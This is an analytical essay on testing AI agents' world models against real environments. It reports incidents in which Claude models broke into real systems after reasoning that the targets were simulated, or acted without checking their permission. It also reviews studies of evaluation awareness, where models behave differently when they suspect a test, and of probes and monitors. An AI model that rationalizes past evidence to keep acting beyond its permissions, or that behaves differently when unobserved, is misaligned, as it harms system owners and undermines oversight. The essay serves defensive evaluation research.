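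For the internal model, the researchers also compared answers that continued with answers that stopped. In 225 of 300 answers, the model wrote that it would not proceed if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those it carried on, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of the 210 showed stable signs of rationalization. There were no such signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This doesn't rule out the benign reading, because an answer that ends in stopping contains no argument for continuing. The comparison group may also have been small. If it contained only the 15 remaining answers, there would be about a 48% chance of finding no signs even if the underlying rate were the same.

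In the internal model's original run, the NLA consistently indicated rationalization at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the researchers found no evidence of hidden doubts. They report no activation results for Opus 4.7. Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 readouts inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, which seems right.

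### False belief, unused belief or biased reasoning

The simplest explanation is that the models sincerely believed something false. This fits the internal model fairly well, since it tested its environment, gave mostly consistent answers, and left its targets alone when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. One result also suggests that the Mythos 5 log was enough to mislead a reader that wasn't trying to win an exercise. A monitoring system built on another Claude model flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50% when it saw only the tool calls, their results and the user's messages. However, false belief alone doesn't explain why Mythos 5's reasoning was so one-sided to begin with, when fresh copies of the model read most of the same evidence correctly.

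A second possibility is that Mythos 5 represented its target as real but didn't use this in choosing its actions, which would resemble the value-policy dissociation that Luo and colleagues found in mazes. The "real" signals at 44 actions and the unchanged behaviour at action 67 support this. But the model abandoned its original route when a tool result made it explicit that the host was live, so its choices do depend on this information once it is clear enough. The activation evidence is also too weak to show that the model had a settled belief. It seems more likely that Mythos 5 had some doubt and gave it too little weight, which would be recklessness, a fault in its preferences more than in its world model.

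The third explanation is that the goal of finishing the task biased how the models interpreted evidence. This explains why their errors nearly always favoured continuing, and why both Mythos 5 and the internal model looked for a simulated substitute after learning that a target was real. But a language model also tends to stay consistent with its own earlier text, whatever its goal, so an early guess that the internet was simulated could have reinforced itself.

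The existing experiments don't separate these two sources of bias. The internal model stopped when it was given a way to quit, but the researchers don't report whether it also judged the evidence more accurately. They could show the model pairs of logs with identical evidence, where it can quit without penalty in only one, and ask for the probability that the internet is real. If the estimates differ, the pressure to finish is affecting the model's judgment.

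Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what counts as a belief and what the evidence meant. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", saying it was more uncertain after the recent incident disclosures.

The explanation differs across the three models. Mythos 5 probably combined a biased reading of the evidence with too little concern about being wrong. The internal model's main failure was reaching a false belief through biased reasoning. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real. It needed to check whether it had permission, but it almost never did so until someone asked.

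## How to test an agent's internal model against the real environment

Anthropic ran its experiments after its models had broken into other people's systems. A company can look for similar errors before it gives an agent access to anything valuable. A tester lists facts about the environment, builds pairs of logs that differ in one fact, and compares the probe's readings with the agent's answers and actions. The tester then repeats the comparison in a new environment and in an environment that has changed. Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have published a test that includes all of them.

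### A list of facts with known answers

A test can only find errors about the facts it includes. The seven world-model components in *Agentic Cognitive Depth* are a good starting point for listing facts to test. Upreti and colleagues proposed them as part of a framework and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that the components overlap, since knowing what a tool does is a special case of knowing what causes what, but overlap does little harm in a checklist. The last three rows of the table add reversibility, permission and the age of the agent's information, which are not separate components in the framework. The facts in the table are invented.

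| Component | Statement to test | Truth | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The connection leads to the live database | True | Server settings |
| Tools and actions | The tool asks for confirmation before deleting | False | Trial on a copy |
| Environment dynamics | Each night's backup overwrites the last one | True | Backup schedule |
| Self-model (abilities and limits) | The agent has read the table's rules | False | The agent's log |
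| Other agents and people | An auditor needs the old records this week | True | The auditor |
| Task (the goal behind the request) | The employee wants the invoices deleted too | False | The employee |
| Causes | Without the cascade rule, the invoices would survive | True | Trial on a copy |
| Reversibility | Someone can restore the deleted rows | False | An attempt to restore them on a copy |
| Permission | The employee may order deletions from the live database | False | Access policy |
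| Time since last verified | The agent checked the backup within the past hour | False | Times in the log |

The tester should also record whether the agent's log contains enough information to determine each fact. If the log contains nothing about the auditor, the right answer is "unknown", as in the quizzes built from ground truth in section 7.

The tester can establish many of these facts on a live system with read-only queries. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that uses such queries to predict what an action would do without carrying it out. The paper also proves that choosing the queries one at a time can take far fewer of them than choosing them all in advance. Suppose each record points to one of ten possible next records, and the relevant fact is three steps away. Someone who reads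 each answer before choosing the next query needs at most four reads, while someone who has to choose every query in advance may need hundreds to be right 90% of the time. A tester can work through the database in the same way, from the customer table to its cascade rule, then to the invoices and the people who use them.

### Pairs of logs that differ in one fact

If two logs differ only in whether the customer database's backup succeeded, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the word "failed". A better pair swaps two results:

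- In log A, the customer database's backup succeeded and the payroll database's backup failed.
- In log B, the customer database's backup failed and the payroll database's backup succeeded.

Both logs contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that only counts words can't separate them. The instruction and the available commands also stay the same, as in Jiao and Anderson's pairs that changed only a tool's description. The payroll line should come first in half of the pairs, so that the position of "failed" doesn't reveal the answer.

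The layout of the prompts also has to stay the same. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate test questions from ordinary chat messages. When a language model rewrote the chat messages in the layout of a test, the probe classified 94.5% of them as test questions. A second probe, trained on examples of both categories in both layouts, made this mistake only 7.2% of the time. But it classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, so it may have learned to recognize its training sources rather than tests in general.

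Upreti and colleagues suggest scoring how often an agent's behaviour changes when an edit matters and how often it stays the same when the edit is irrelevant. For example, swapping the backup results of the payroll and website databases should not affect whether the agent deletes customer records. The test needs a fair number of pairs, since with 100 pairs a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

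### Three measurements on each pair

The tester trains a probe on some of the pairs and uses the rest for the test. In each test log, the probe reads the activations just before the agent chooses its next command. The tester then copies the run and asks the agent in the copy whether anyone could restore the deleted rows. The original run continues without the question, which might otherwise remind the agent to check. The tester repeats each run several times because the agent's choices vary.

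In this table, "yes" means the measurement differs between logs A and B in the right direction. For the action, this means the agent deletes the records when the customer backup succeeded and does not delete them when it failed.

| Probe | Answer | Action | Likely interpretation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent encodes the fact, can state it and acts on it | Transplant activations between the logs to see whether the action depends on them |
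| Yes | Yes | No | The agent gives the loss little weight, or doesn't connect the fact with its command | Describe the loss as serious and rerun |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agent acts on the fact but reports it wrongly | Reword the question |
| Yes | No | No | The network has the information but doesn't use it, or the probe computes it | Run a control task and a text baseline |
| No | Yes | Yes | The probe misses information that the agent has | Try other layers and tokens |
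| No | Yes | No | The agent works out the fact only when someone asks | Require an answer before every deletion |
| No | No | Yes | The action depends on a cue that the other measurements miss | Look for unintended differences between the logs |
| No | No | No | The agent hasn't connected the backup with the deletion | State the backup's status next to the command |

These interpretations are tentative, since a badly worded question or a weak probe can produce several of the same patterns. When the action doesn't change, the tester also needs to record whether the agent deleted in both logs or stopped in both, because the first destroys data and the second only delays the work.

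The results can differ from one fact to another. When asked, Opus 4.7 conceded that it lacked permission, but it rarely raised the question while acting, so permission might fit the sixth row even if the same agent handled backups well. A good record on ordinary tasks doesn't rule this out. Upreti and colleagues use "capability overstatement" to mean a high benchmark score combined with a low score on a specific ability. An agent that completes every deletion but never accounts for backups would be an example.

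### New environments and changed ones

A probe that works on one company's logs may fail on another's, just as Jiao and Anderson's probe failed on unfamiliar benchmarks. The tester should therefore keep the probe, layer and alarm threshold unchanged and repeat the test on a different system, such as a file server whose logs describe backups in different words.

The environment can also change after the agent has checked it. Suppose the agent confirms at step 5 that a backup exists, and an administrator removes it at step 20. If the log doesn't show the removal, a probe that still reads "backup exists" is working correctly. The tester should measure whether the agent checks again before it deletes the records at step 40.

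The tester can use another pair of logs to see whether the agent keeps track of how old its information is. In one log the agent checked the backup two minutes ago, and in the other it checked nine days ago. An agent that keeps track should check again more often in the second case.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Matched pairs contain equal numbers of safe and dangerous cases, but most of an agent's real tool calls are probably safe. Consider a probe that catches 90% of dangerous calls and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. On 100 pairs, it would raise 95 flags and be right about 90 of them, or 95%. Here is the same probe on 10,000 tool calls, of which 100 are dangerous:

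| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or 15%. In general, the share of correct flags is

dt / (dt + (1 − d)f),

where d is the share of calls that are dangerous, t is the share of dangerous calls that the probe catches, and f is the share of safe calls that it flags. For half of the flags to be right in this example, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%.

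This probe is already very good. Its AUROC is about 0.98 if its scores for safe and dangerous calls follow bell curves of equal width. The household-robot probe caught 69% of dangerous instructions and flagged 35% of safe ones. With the same share of dangerous cases, it would raise 3,534 flags, of which 2% would be correct.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. If it triggers an automatic query about the backup, 585 queries are a very small burden. Assuming the query always prevents the damage, querying is worthwhile whenever the harm from a dangerous call is at least 6.5 times the burden of a query (585/90). If every flag interrupts an employee, the employee may start approving them without looking. In both cases, the ten dangerous calls that weren't flagged still get through.

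### When the agent recognizes a test

A test may not predict what an agent will do in real use if the agent can tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study by Needham and colleagues that identified several signs of a test, including evaluation-specific terms, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations. A copied database full of customers named "Test User" would also be a sign.

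In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In 2025, Needham and colleagues reported AUROCs of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for agents' transcripts, but the two studies are hard to compare because they used different transcripts and questions.

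Some of this ability may come from recognizing writing style. In a separate experiment on real-use transcripts, which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. The benchmark also prompts models directly to judge whether a transcript is a test, so it doesn't measure how often they make that judgment unprompted.

Unprompted mentions of being tested are also a poor guide to whether a model recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI figures for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet without being asked, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s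 Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's estimate that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested.

Activations could in principle reveal suspicions that a model doesn't express. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probed six open models and separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of evaluation awareness. Across prompts, the probe's score correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test, mostly no better than random directions did. Devbunova's result suggests that the probe may have been detecting benchmark style, which would explain the weak correlation.

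The evidence on steering is mixed. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing activations towards "evaluation" raised a language-model judge's rating of expressed evaluation awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models. That study also probed 35 open models, and the highest AUROC, 0.86, came from a model with one billion parameters. Such a small model seems more likely to encode simple features of test prompts than a sophisticated suspicion of being tested.

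Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know whether a model had classified a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it had, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. None of the ten linear probes or two other kinds of tool they used could reliably predict the symbol from earlier activations.

This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect hidden awareness, but it provides little evidence about agents. When the prompt identified the model as one that uses the symbol, the model included it in 99.7% of answers to general-knowledge test questions but in at most 0.2% of answers on two agent benchmarks. Telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the agent figures only to 6.3% and 0.4%, so the symbol can't be a complete record of what the model recognizes.

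Recognizing a test can also change behaviour in different directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning showed suspicion that a user was testing its abilities than when it showed suspicion that the user was testing its limits. A database agent that thinks a deletion is a test of skill might therefore be more willing to carry it out.

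When Anthropic used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a Claude system card reporting that random steering had substantially smaller effects than one of the awareness-related directions. These results suggest that the model behaves somewhat worse when it isn't considering whether it is being tested. But Anthropic points out that considering this may be part of how the model recognizes attempts at misuse. If so, suppressing it makes the model behave worse than it would in real use.

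Another problem with simulated tests is that a model that says it is in a simulation is correct, and it might behave differently on a real system. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic had not anticipated the original incident from its pre-release tests, partly because none of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test.

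A tester can avoid the problem by letting the agent read the live database and intercepting the first command that would change it. If the agent then says the database is simulated, it is wrong, and the tester can record whether it would have deleted the records. The agent's account should also lack write permission in case the interception fails, although an agent that checks its permissions would discover this.

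The run has to end at that command unless something supplies a convincing reply. The simulator built by Li and colleagues could do this. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 33% of the time in a single attempt with this simulator, compared with 2% with one that predicted each reply from a fixed prompt. However, a wrong reply could still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

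### Agents that write down a map first

A designer could avoid some of the difficulty of reading activations by having the agent write down its world model. *MAP* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates exploring from acting. The agent first learns general rules, such as which commands an environment accepts, and then explores the setting of its task. It writes a map of where things are and what actions do to them, and uses the map to carry out the task. In the household simulator ALFWorld, this method raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 58.5% to 71.5% within the same limit on total steps, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 96.6% to 99.6%.

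The researchers also had models answer questions using only their written maps, then compared the answers with the simulator's true state. They report high accuracy on where objects were, what the agent could do with them, what was absent or impossible, and how to approach the task.

A written map for the database agent might contain the entry "customer backup succeeded, checked nine days ago". An employee or a program could check this entry against the server before the agent acts, and the software could block deletions whenever the entry is more than a day old. Upreti and colleagues propose more formal versions, such as a machine-checkable list of each tool's requirements and effects. They predict that agents with explicit models will do better on their criteria, but nobody has tested this.

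A map can also go out of date while the agent is using it. Liu and colleagues moved the target objects partway through tasks and compared three versions of the same small model. One had no extra training, one had trained on records of experts completing tasks, and one had trained on records of agents that mapped first.

| Training | Success, objects unmoved | Success, objects moved | Explored again after the move |
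|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 45.6% | 62.8% |
| Expert records | 78.2% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| Map-then-act records | 87.1% | 79.5% | 80.9% |

The model trained on mapping kept 91% of its original success rate, compared with 83% for the one trained on expert records. That suggests it learned to update its information as well as to collect it. But it didn't explore again in about a fifth of cases, and an agent that failed to notice a removed backup that often would be unsafe.

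Exploration is also riskier on a live system. In a household game, an agent can try an action to find out what it does, but it can't safely delete a customer record from a live database to learn how a cascade rule works. It would have to restrict itself to reading the live system and run any experiments on a disposable copy.

Even when its map is accurate, an agent may act on other information. The model also has its log and general knowledge from training, and it can act on any of the three. When Liu and colleagues removed the map's entries about layout, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 71.5% to 56.6%, so its actions clearly depended on those entries. But removing the entries about the effects of actions lowered Qwen3-32B's rate only from 84.0% to 83.3%, probably because the larger model had most of that information from other sources. If so, checking those entries would reveal little about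 what the model acts on. The written map may also leave out information that the model has, as Zhang and colleagues concluded from their spatial tests.

The tester can measure how much the agent relies on an entry in its map by making that entry false. Suppose the log shows a failed backup, and the tester changes the map to say that the backup succeeded. If the agent deletes the records, it is relying on the map, and an error there could cause real damage. If it refuses because of the failed backup in the log, it is relying on the log instead, and checking the map gives less protection than it seems to. Ideally, the agent would notice the conflict and query the backup again before doing anything else.
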